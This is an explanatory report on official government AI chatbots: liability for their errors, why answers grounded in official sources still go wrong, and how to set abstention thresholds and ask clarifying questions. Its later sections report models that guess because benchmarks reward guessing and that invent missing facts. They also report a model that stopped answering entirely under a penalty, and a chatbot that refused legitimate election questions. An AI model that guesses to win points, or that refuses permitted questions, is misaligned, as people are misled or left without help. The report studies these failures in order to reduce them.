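The German case concerned advertising. A company run by two doctors offered beauty treatments, and its website chatbot falsely described the doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for its statements, whatever data its makers had used to train or ground it. The court ordered the false claims to stop and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the issue was new.

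*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a research paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages for the German parliament, describes an earlier case in Kiel, Germany, with the same outcome. A website used its operator's own AI software to answer search queries, and the software published false information that damaged a business. The court held the operator liable because it had chosen to use the software and had presented the results as its own.

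These are modest precedents. Moffatt comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the claims but did not compensate any customer. DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. But under a law California passed in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

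A government could not blame its chatbot any more than Air Canada could, but the U.S. federal government would not need to, because the law excludes the kind of claim Moffatt won. His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of wrongdoing by its staff, but not for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. In Richmond's case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that exclusion as evidence that Congress had considered such claims and decided not to pay them. Publishing the correct information also protected the government more than it protected Air Canada, which lost despite its accurate web page. The Idaho farmers lost because the accurate regulation was in the Federal Register.

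### A proposal to protect users from penalties

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky propose a compromise. Users who reasonably relied on an agency's automated tool could use its answer as a defence against penalties, but they would still owe any tax and would not receive a benefit that the law denied them. As UNC School of Law reports, ACUS did not adopt this proposal.

A second part of the proposal would go further and require the agency to stand by any statement that a tool gives every user without asking about their circumstances, as long as the statement did not conflict with formal law. Blank and Osofsky would not extend this to tools that respond to personal details, partly because people could deliberately enter false ones. Someone could ask whether the cost of new equipment is deductible, leave out that the equipment has nothing to do with a business, and rely on the favourable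 reply.

The two professors had scripted tools in mind, and a generative chatbot does not fit neatly into their categories. If a user asks only "When is form X due?", the answer ought to be the same for everyone, but the software may give different wording or a different date each time. Once users enter facts about themselves, the answer is personal. In practice, most users of a generative chatbot could probably expect only the protection from penalties.

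One objection is that officials should not be able to change the law by misdescribing it. In Richmond's case, the Court gave the example of officials who dislike a new limit on benefits and tell everyone that it does not apply. Estoppel would turn their advice into law. This is a powerful argument against paying benefits that Congress has ruled out, but a much weaker one against penalty relief, which leaves the tax rules as they are. Congress has already provided a reasonable-cause defence, and the Court listed several statutes that protect people who relied on official advice.

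In his separate opinion, Justice White saw "a world of difference" between ordering the government to break a statute and stopping it from using a discretionary power in a particular case. An agency often has discretion over whether to penalise someone for following its own answer. The Treasury could probably carry out part of the proposal without Congress, because a Treasury regulation lists the sources a taxpayer may use to show a reasonable basis.

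Cost is a more practical concern. The Court feared "endless litigation over both real and imagined claims of misinformation", and pointed out that even bad claims would be expensive to defend against. It also thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees. With a chatbot, a transcript can show what the user asked and what the chatbot answered, so an imagined claim is easier to dismiss than one about a conversation at a counter in 1974. An agency can also test its chatbot, which it can't do with every conversation its staff have. But one fault in a chatbot can mislead thousands of people at once, and all of them might claim relief. The government would still collect the tax in those cases and lose only the penalties, which seems fair when the agency caused the mistakes.

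Blank and Osofsky also address abuse. A user would have to show that relying on the tool was reasonable, which would exclude anyone who had entered false facts. Some rules, including the IRS's, also require taxpayers to disclose what they relied on if they want to use it as a defence, and people gaming the system would presumably rather not draw attention to themselves.

The objection that deserves the most attention is that agencies might stop helping. The Court reasoned that if every mistake created a liability, the government would cut back on the information it gives and control it strictly. That would most hurt people who can't afford private advice, who are also the people the proposal is meant to protect.

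Blank and Osofsky expect the opposite effect, that officials would take more care over statements their agency has to stand by. Neither side offers measurements. Zelenak suggested in 2025 that agencies avoided generative chatbots because they feared public humiliation if a wrong answer went viral, not because they feared liability. He put the chances of any federal agency offering one at "practically nil", but America.gov opened the following year. If fear of embarrassment did not stop the government, a narrow protection against penalties probably wouldn't either. HM Revenue and Customs accepts a wider obligation than the one Blank and Osofsky propose, and it still publishes a great deal of guidance.

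The proposal helps only people whose answer was too generous. The student who needlessly reported her scholarship as income faces no penalty, so a defence against penalties does not help her. Cauble has argued that there is no good policy reason to refuse relief to taxpayers in this position. Congress gave that kind of relief to Social Security claimants after Hansen lost her case, and it could extend the rule, which covers wrong information from the agency's employees, to chatbots and other automated tools.

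## Why does an assistant limited to official sources still get things wrong?

An official chatbot can give a wrong answer even when every document it uses comes from the government. Its search may miss the right page, or the language model may misread the page or leave out a condition. Sometimes the page itself is out of date, or it simplifies the law so much that a faithful summary misleads people. The right fix depends on the cause, since a better model cannot correct an outdated fee listed on the page, and correcting the page does not help if the search never finds it.

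### Answers that leave out a condition

In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes guidance for people who may not be able to pay a tax adviser, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes several of the answers. In one question, an imagined pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The chatbot's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

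That is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. Suppose the pensioner also earns £4,000 from a part-time job:

£33,000 + £4,000 = £37,000

The total is £2,000 over the limit, so the "No" is wrong. The pensioner never mentioned a job, and the chatbot had no way of knowing about one. It could have asked about other income, or opened with "That depends on your total income."

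Further down, the answer did suggest checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the correct guidance, but someone who read only the first line would have missed this. A grader who checked only whether the answer mentioned the threshold would have passed it, even though the answer gave its conclusion before the condition that could make that conclusion wrong.

LITRG got a worse answer when it asked whether capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value, would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no tax would be due, but British tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. If someone bought a second home for £150,000 and gave it to his sister when it was worth £250,000, he would have to account for a gain of £100,000, although she paid him nothing. The chatbot may have applied the rule for gifts between spouses,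 which usually aren't taxed, but LITRG doesn't identify the cause.

The chatbot did much better when LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. It gave the correct threshold of £10,000, warned that other factors might still require a return, and explained how else the tax might be collected. So it can include conditions, but it doesn't do so reliably. LITRG found lower accuracy than the 90% the Government Digital Service reports across all topics, but LITRG gives no score and tested only a small sample of tax questions.

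An official assistant's sources can leave out details it needs. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot's sources do not include the tax authority's manuals, which set out detailed interpretations for its staff. If an exception appears only in a manual, the chatbot cannot find it.

### How often models fail to find the right page

LITRG could see only the finished answers. To find out where errors begin, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (*CIVI*, 2026) tested ten language models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Experts chose 576 government web pages, divided equally among federal, state or provincial, and local bodies. A language model wrote questions from each page, and two researchers checked every question against its source. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct. A model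 had to choose exactly the right set, so an answer that missed one condition counted as wrong.

The models could search the web and open up to ten pages per question. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right and the weakest got 45%. On a sample of 150 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93%. The five were volunteers from the researchers' personal networks, so they may have been better at answering these questions than most people who need a benefit.

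Average accuracy across the ten models fell from 66% on federal questions to 63% on state or provincial ones and 57% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains fewer local pages. But GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones, perhaps because it used search on 93% of the local questions and only 40% of the federal ones.

The researchers then examined every wrong answer. They switched off the model's search, gave it the page the question had come from, and asked again. If the model was still wrong, they classed the error as a comprehension failure. If it was now right, they went back to the record of its first attempt to see whether it had searched and whether it had found that page. This gave them four types of failure:

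| Type of failure | What happened at the first attempt | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search bypass | The model answered from memory without searching. | 34.5% |
| Retrieval failure | The model searched but did not find the source page. | 37.6% |
| Grounding failure | The model found the source page but still answered wrongly. | About a quarter |
| Comprehension failure | The model answered wrongly, and did so again when given the page. | 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model |

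In about 72% of the wrong answers, the model was not given the page it needed. Grounding failures, where the model had the page but still answered incorrectly, are harder to explain because it could answer correctly when given that page alone. The other search results may have interfered.

Comprehension failures were rare, but one shows that a model can quote a rule correctly and still misapply it. Under Australia's scheme to help parents pay for child care, a child at secondary school may still qualify if the child needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 was given this text and repeated both conditions, but then chose the option "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision". The parents of a 15-year-old without a disability would wrongly conclude from that option that they could claim.

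These figures don't give an error rate for official chatbots. Liu and colleagues tested general assistants that searched the open web through a single search service, and asked every question in English. Each question could be answered from one page, so they did not test cases like the carer's, where the earnings limit and the duty to report a new job were in separate passages. They also counted a retrieval failure whenever a model missed the original page, even if it found the same rule on another. AI companies have since released newer models, which would probably score higher.

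A closed system would also have a different mix of failures. GOV.UK Chat searches its own collection before it answers a question about guidance, so search bypass should be rare. Retrieval failure remains possible, and it was the largest category in the study even with search bypass included. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which software searched the web once, using the user's exact question, and gave the model the top three results. This raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over no search. In Portugal, searching a collection of official pages improved the answers considerably. The two studies scored answers differently, but the comparison suggests that a single search is much more useful when the collection is small and relevant.

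### Search errors among official pages

Even in a small official collection, a search can rank the wrong document first. In *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, Cruz Degante (2026) describes an assistant he designed for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. It covers 1,143 government procedures and has a directory of 924 offices. He tested it with 130 questions about procedures in the collection. When the search covered only the procedures, it ranked the right one first for 119 questions. When he added the office directory to the same index, it did so for only 111.

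The directory entries were correct, but they were short and named the same departments as the procedures, so the search ranked some of them above the longer entries that people needed. Cruz Degante put the directory in a separate index, which restored the eight lost answers.

He found a different problem when people introduced themselves. If someone typed "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark", the search tended to return welfare programmes, because their descriptions resembled the first half of the sentence. His software now removes introductions like this before searching. It keeps them if the rest of the question mentions something such as a grant, a discount or a disability, because the introduction may contain the detail that qualifies the person for help.

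The Government Digital Service also reports that some edge cases remain in GOV.UK Chat's search by meaning, though it gives no examples. It has experimented with hybrid search, which usually combines search by meaning with search for exact words, and is still working on retrieval.

### When the model fills a gap

If the search returns nothing on a point, the model may answer as if the missing information meant "no". *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which covers RAG systems in general, gives the example of a question about how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The documents covered that year but did not mention fundraising. The system answered that the company had raised no money, when it should have said that it could not tell.

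When an assistant wrongly fills a gap in official guidance, its answer can look like a rule. Suppose a carer asks whether a grandparent can claim a grant, and the passages the assistant finds mention only parents and spouses. "No, grandparents cannot claim" may seem a reasonable reading, but the passages may have mentioned parents and spouses only as examples.

The same classification includes systems that rely on what the model learned in training instead of the documents they retrieved. This is a particular risk for government chatbots, because the model may have learned an earlier version of the same guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that GOV.UK is an important part of the text used to train language models. A model might therefore give last year's benefit rate from its training when the retrieved passage doesn't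 include the current one.

Majithia and colleagues generated 22,066 questions and answers from GOV.UK pages and used them to test 11 models. The models' accuracy varied widely from one answer to the next, and they seldom declined to answer. The researchers tested the models themselves, not an official chatbot built on them, but their results suggest that a model will rarely decline to answer a question its sources don't cover unless its builders make it.

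### Guidance that makes complex law look simple

Even if the search and the model both work perfectly, the answer can be no more accurate than the official guidance it draws on. Blank and Osofsky introduced the term "simplexity" in 2017 for official explanations that make complex law look simple. Readers who follow such an explanation can get the law wrong.

Blank and Osofsky think automated tools make this worse, because people expect them to give simpler explanations than a leaflet would. In an example from their study of Emma, the scripted immigration chatbot, a permanent resident of the United States wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative and asks whether permanent residents can leave for that long. Emma replies that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status.

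This is accurate about her residence status. But to become a citizen, she normally needs five years of continuous residence, and an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can convince the immigration agency that it didn't. The trip could therefore delay her citizenship. Blank and Osofsky found a warning, but she would see it only if she followed a link with no obvious bearing on her question and then read the text that opened beneath the chat.

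A lawyer would probably have asked about her plans. Emma matched her question to the topic of permanent residence and answered only that.

In other cases the simplified answer conflicts with the law on the point the user asked about. The IRS tool asked the parents of the student with a swimming scholarship, mentioned earlier, whether the money was payment for services. They answered that all of it was, because she had to attend swim meets and fundraising events. The tool then told them the scholarship was taxable, so she reported it as income. But a formal IRS ruling from 1977 treats an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student could not take part, for instance because of an injury, and the tool never asked about that. A generative chatbot that faithfully summarised the tool's explanation would be fully grounded in an official source and could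 still misstate the law.

An assistant limited to official guidance can repeat errors in that guidance, and officials may not notice. In *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, law professor Lawsky notes that the guidance is sometimes arguably wrong, and offers an explanation for why the people Blank and Osofsky interviewed were so sure their tools were correct. The tools mostly deliver pieces of existing guidance, sometimes in even fewer words, so anyone who believes the guidance is accurate will believe the pieces are too.

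Short answers are useful because people are more likely to read them. One official told Blank and Osofsky that testing had shown "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Few people would finish an answer that contained every exception in immigration law. Blank and Osofsky conclude that simple answers about complicated law will inevitably depart from it. That is probably true in general, but some departures are easy to avoid. Emma's answer needed only one more sentence, warning that an absence of more than six months can affect a later application for citizenship.

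### Old pages that are still online

Guidance can also go out of date after an agency publishes it. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, in which someone searched Google for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI summary at the top of the results gave a fee of £13 online or £40 by post. Since 1 February 2026, registering a company has cost £100 online or £124 by post.

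Both sets of figures came from GOV.UK. The department responsible had updated the main page on registering a company, but an old, neglected page still gave the earlier fees. Hardly anyone would have found that page before AI search, but it matched the question more closely because it mentioned charities.

Google made this mistake, not GOV.UK Chat, but an official chatbot could make it too if both pages were in its collection. GOV.UK Chat gives newer material more weight, which should help but cannot solve the problem completely. The old page may look new because someone corrected a link on it last month without noticing the outdated fee.

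Di Tunno and Starr found 150 pages in their department's area that were meant to give current information but had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. The department considered adding a notice that the pages were out of date, but users had skipped such notices in earlier research, and it also wanted to be certain that AI tools would not use the pages. It decided to redirect visitors elsewhere, including to archived copies.

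Removing a page can be difficult. Wilson (2026), in *Content isn't static*, reviewed pages for the same department and often could not tell who was responsible for them. Government reorganisations had moved policies from one department to another, but the labels on the pages had stayed the same. Staff recognised the subject but not the page, and they were reluctant to delete something they hadn't written, so when in doubt they left it online.

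Changes that happen without a new law are also easy to miss. An American official told Blank and Osofsky that updating a tool was easier when there was "an active change" than when guidance had slowly gone out of date. A chatbot's search index can match the current website exactly and still contain outdated pages.

### Official pages that disagree

The two company registration fees show how official pages can conflict when one is out of date. Press releases cause a less obvious conflict. In a reply to a reader, Di Tunno wrote that AI tools sometimes take figures from press releases, especially when the main guidance has since changed. A press release announcing a new rate was accurate when it was published, and there may be no reason to correct it, but it can cause errors when software treats it as current guidance. GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance, which should exclude most press releases,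 but a chatbot that covers a whole website would need a way to tell an announcement from a rule.

Official pages can also be consistent with each other but each give only part of the rules. Di Tunno and Starr note that guidance in some sectors is spread across several departments and regulators, and they give commercial brewing as an example of an activity that needs a single page listing all the rules. If a brewer asked a chatbot what permissions she needed and it found only the tax authority's page, it might explain alcohol duty correctly but leave out food safety. She could then open without a permission she needed, even though the answer matched its source.

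### Questions for another level of government

People don't always know which government is responsible for a service, so they ask the wrong assistant. Cruz Degante studied 380 real queries to the Tlaxcala assistant over eight weeks and found that about one in eight concerned federal or municipal services. The state's documents could not answer these questions. If someone asked about a federal permit and the state issued one with a nearly identical name, the assistant could retrieve an official, current page about the wrong permit.

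The Tlaxcala assistant has a filter for questions outside the state's powers. Keeping such a filter accurate takes work, because Cruz Degante wrote its rules for one portal and warns that another government would have to adjust them. A national chatbot avoids some of this difficulty, but it may find the national rule and miss a stricter local one. In the study by Liu and colleagues, models did worst on local rules.

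### How readable is official guidance to AI systems?

In *RADAR*, a World Bank study of 166 countries, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) measured how well general AI systems could use official information. They asked four models about 20 services, such as renewing an identity card or claiming unemployment benefit, then asked where to find out more and how long the process would take. Two LLM judges scored the answers out of 10. Countries averaged about 7.8, and scores tended to be higher for those whose main administrative language was common on the web.

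The study did not check whether the answers were true, because that would have meant verifying 20 services in every country. The judges scored answers on whether they were specific and detailed, open about their limits, and supported by official sources. An answer giving the old £13 fee with a link to the neglected GOV.UK page could have scored well. The results therefore show that models can often find and use official guidance, but not that people who follow their answers will do the right thing.

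Jordan and colleagues recommend that governments keep pages current, use the same terms throughout, and state clearly who is eligible and where each rule applies. Most of this would help human readers too. An official chatbot already has its documents, so clearly stated conditions matter more for it than pages that are easy to find on the web. For example, if the guidance on winter fuel payments used "total taxable income" every time it mentioned the £35,000 limit, a model would be less likely to compare the limit with a pension alone.

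A little evidence suggests that rewriting guidance improves AI answers. Di Tunno reports that Microsoft's Copilot used to say that any holiday home being let out must have an energy rating of E or higher. After his department published a page bringing together the rules for holiday lets, Copilot said that the requirement depends on several factors. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and Copilot may have changed in the meantime. The department is buying software to track many more AI answers, including which of its pages they cite.

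## When should the assistant decline, ask or hand over?

Even with better guidance and better search, an official chatbot will sometimes be wrong, so its builders have to decide what it should do when an answer is uncertain. It can answer anyway, ask the user for a missing fact, give only the part it can support, or hand the user over to someone able to answer. Declining to answer avoids mistakes but leaves the user without help.

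### A threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong answer costs k points, and a handover costs h points because of the time and trouble involved. If the chance that the chatbot is right is p, the average value of an answer is:

p − k(1 − p)

The value of a handover is −h. The chatbot should answer when answering is worth more, which works out as:

p > (k − h) / (1 + k)

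With k = 9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. If handover has no penalty, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. If h = 0.5, it is 8.5/10, or 85%. The chatbot should accept a little more risk in the second case because handover is a worse alternative. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The value of k should depend on the question. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours wastes a trip, but someone who gets the wrong appeal deadline may lose months of benefit. The values of k in this table are only illustrations:

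| Question | k | Threshold if handover is free | Threshold if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the office open? | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| How much can I earn and keep the grant? | 9 | 90% | 85% |
| What is the last day I can appeal? | 99 | 99% | 98.5% |

If the chatbot used a single threshold for every topic, it would either block harmless questions or take too many risks with deadlines. The officials who handle appeals and repayments are probably better placed to set k than the engineers, because they see how mistakes harm people. But even they can't foresee every case. For example, opening hours matter a great deal to someone handing in a form on the last day, and the chatbot may not know it is the last day.

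### More answers or fewer mistakes

A higher threshold reduces the answer rate, but it should also reduce the selective error rate, the share of given answers that are wrong. Imagine 1,000 questions. The chatbot has a 98% chance of being right on 600 of them, 92% on 200, 80% on 120 and 50% on the remaining 80. With k = 9 and h = 0.5, the results are:

| Threshold | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective error rate | Total points |
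|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 280 |
| 85% | 80% | 28 | 3.5% | 420 |
| 75% | 92% | 52 | 5.7% | 360 |
| None | 100% | 92 | 9.2% | 80 |

The 85% threshold does best, as the formula predicts. The strictest threshold produces the fewest errors, but it sends 200 people to a queue with questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly 92% of the time. An answer rate such as GOV.UK Chat's 88% therefore means little without the error rate.

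The rule works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose it is 90% confident on the 120 questions that it gets right only 80% of the time. They now pass the unchanged 85% threshold, and the total falls from 420 points to 360.

A real model's stated confidence can be much further from its accuracy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. The smallest gap among the ten models was 47 points. Questions about benefits are easier, and newer models may be better calibrated, but an agency still shouldn't use a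 model's stated confidence as p until it has checked that confidence against graded answers from its own service.

### Why models guess

Much of the problem comes from how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess might earn a point, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way. The incentive remains when a model can search, because a guess might still earn a point if the search finds nothing useful.

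"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty in advance. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a mistake loses 9 points, which is the k = 9 rule with no penalty for handing over. The paper considers it impractical to base penalties in general tests on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An agency with one service and a known public has a better chance of doing so.

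Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer has not worked well so far. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, and all ten models scored better on the hard exam. But the models' confidence was so poorly calibrated that every score was still below zero, the score a system would get for declining every question.

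Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. A chatbot that declines more often after someone edits its instructions isn't necessarily declining the right questions.

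Chatbots are particularly weak at handling questions with missing facts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, and they often invented the missing fact. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out. Instructions describing when to abstain helped. Current models may do better, but official chatbots get this kind of question all the time, since people rarely know which details the rules depend on.

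Training with penalties can also make a model stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model was trained on school maths problems, with a penalty for wrong answers and no points for "I don't know". The model started out right about 70% of the time, which made answering worthwhile at penalties below 2.34, and at those penalties it kept answering. When the researchers set the penalty at about 9.4, answering was worthwhile only with 90% accuracy. The model reached only 77% to 80%, and within 80 training steps it had stopped answering altogether instead of learning to pick out the problems it could solve reliably.

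### The CitizenQuery benchmark

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, led the work on CitizenQuery, the benchmark built from GOV.UK pages. A language model wrote its questions and expected answers for imagined people of different ages, incomes and education levels, imitating how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100.

Majithia and colleagues tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. The models had no search tool. Software split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer. The score combines precision and recall, the two measures that GOV.UK Chat's LLM judge also uses. If the expected answer has four facts and a model makes six claims, three of them supported, precision is 50% and recall is 75%. The score is:

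2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

These are the results when the models saw no sample answers first:

| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions declined | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
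| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

The medians are higher than the averages because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. When the prompts included three sample answers, six of the averages fell and five rose, and the highest refusal rate was 1.58%. The software that detected refusals mislabelled about one in 150 valid answers as refusals, so most of these rates are hard to tell from zero.

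The benchmark cannot measure how often models answered when they should have declined, because every question has an answer on GOV.UK and a perfect model would never decline. But these models were far from perfect, and a model that almost never declines must be guessing at some of the questions it gets badly wrong.

The scores also have weaknesses. The researchers treated the expected answers as perfect, although a model wrote them, and counted true statements as unsupported if the expected answer didn't include them. Llama 3.1 8B graded all the answers, including its own, so its score may be too high.

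The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3 32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. Asking that question could have prevented the mistake.

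### Ways to spot a doubtful answer

Before it shows the user anything, a system can check whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts passages as sufficient if they contain the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. If someone asks how overtime affects the carer's grant, a page about the grant that never mentions overtime is relevant but not sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified whether the passages were sufficient in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Combining such a check with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

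The models in that study were also right 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient passages, so using the check alone would reject many correct answers. An official chatbot should probably accept that loss, because it couldn't show users an official source for those answers. More seriously, passages can be sufficient and still be wrong or incomplete. The passage with the £150 limit would probably have passed, even though the duty to report a new job appeared elsewhere.

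*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the correct answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was misleading did not solve the problem. A government chatbot could face the same problem when a page lists an outdated fee, because the old figure is just as plausible.

A system can also detect uncertainty by answering the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If the answers disagree, it hands the question over. This might have stopped some of the conflicting replies about rent from New York's chatbot. The method cannot catch a mistake that recurs every time. If the search always misses the passage on reporting a job, all five answers will omit it and still agree. This method needs calibrating too, because four matching answers out of five don't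 mean an 80% chance of being right.

Conformal methods use graded examples to set a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. In one version, specialists grade the claims in several hundred answers, and software gives each claim a confidence score. The software then finds a cut-off that leaves only true claims in, say, at least 90% of those answers, and deletes claims that score below it from new answers. The guarantee depends on the graded and new questions being exchangeable, which roughly means drawn from the same mix.

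*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) reports that a similar method for filtering retrieved passages met its targets for keeping relevant material on two datasets, while cutting the text to as little as a third of its length. But *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that accuracy could fall below the promised level when the graded claims came from a different source than the new ones. Some scoring methods were less affected, but they removed much of the useful content.

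The questions people ask a tax chatbot change before every filing deadline and whenever the government announces a new rate, so the chatbot's guarantee could fail when the most people are using it. The guarantee is also an average across all questions, so the chatbot could meet it while doing poorly on questions about one benefit. Deleting doubtful claims is also risky, because a deleted claim may be the exception that the user needed.

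Other confidence filters also have trouble with new questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a separate selector that decides whether to show a model's answer. On one set of quiz questions, it let more answers through with fewer errors than an ordinary calibrated filter, but the results did not show that it works reliably on other sets. Moon calibrated a filter on one quiz and applied it to another. At a 75% threshold, it did worse there than giving the model "I abstain" as an answer option. An agency should therefore calibrate its filter on questions from its own users, and recalibrate it when the rules or the questions change.

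The simplest method is for staff to list the topics that must go to a person, without using a confidence score. One such topic is whether a time limit has run out, which Alaska's court clerks also have to decline. A list works only if the software recognises the topic. Cruz Degante tested whether a list of terms helped the Tlaxcala assistant recognise questions about federal and municipal services. For 25 test questions that named such a service, the list raised the number the assistant immediately declined from 13 to 25. For another 25 questions in everyday language, the number rose only from 19 to 20. A list that is too broad can also block legitimate questions, which may be why America.gov refused to answer some users' questions about who had won an election.

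### Asking for the missing fact

Cruz Degante's assistant can also ask. It declines when even the best match is very weak or the question concerns an outside body. When several procedures match about equally well, it shows a menu with the agency and cost of each, and otherwise it answers. He compared this with a simple cut-off that either answered or declined, using 200 questions, 130 of which the state's documents could answer:

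| | Answer or decline | Answer, ask or decline |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions wrongly declined | 38 of 130 | 4 of 130 |
| Outside questions wrongly answered | 6 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Resolved immediately | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Resolved after allowing for users who leave | 76.5% | 70.9% |

Asking users to choose from a menu almost eliminated wrong refusals without increasing wrong answers to questions outside the chatbot's scope. But in eight weeks of real use, 16 of the 30 people who saw a menu left without choosing. The other 14 reached the right procedure. If everyone who left went without an answer, the simpler design resolved more questions. However, some of them may have found what they needed in the menu, because in the test the right procedure was at the top of 70 of the 76 menus shown for valid questions. Some of the rules fit only this portal, so another government would probably get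 lower scores at first.

The threshold rule can account for users who leave when the chatbot asks them a question. Suppose 14 of 30 users reply, the chatbot then answers them correctly 98% of the time, and each user who leaves loses it 0.5 points. With k = 9, asking is worth about 0.11 points on average. Answering immediately is worth more only if the chance of being right is above about 91%. Below that, the chatbot should ask rather than hand over, because a handover loses 0.5 points.

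Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a design for a system that finds food pantries, which give free food to people who need it. If a user doesn't mention a location, the system asks for a city, county or postcode before it searches. It then filters about 800 pantries in Kansas by fixed facts and checks details such as whether visitors need identification.

The researchers ran 1,000 artificial queries through 16 models. With a plain text search, the answer met all the user's conditions in 64% of queries. Storing locations and opening hours as structured data raised that to 88% and reduced the share of answers that named a pantry not in the directory from 10.5% to 2.1%. The researchers did not test the clarifying question separately, so the improvement is evidence for structured data more than for asking.

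### A clarifying question and a partial answer

Suppose a user of the invented carer's grant writes, "I've been offered a job at £165 a week. Can I keep my carer's grant?" The guidance sets a limit of £150 after tax, so the answer depends on whether the £165 is before or after tax. A good clarifying question would be:

> Is £165 your pay before or after tax? You can choose "I'm not sure". You can keep the grant if you earn up to £150 a week after tax. If you take the job, you must report it within 14 days of starting.

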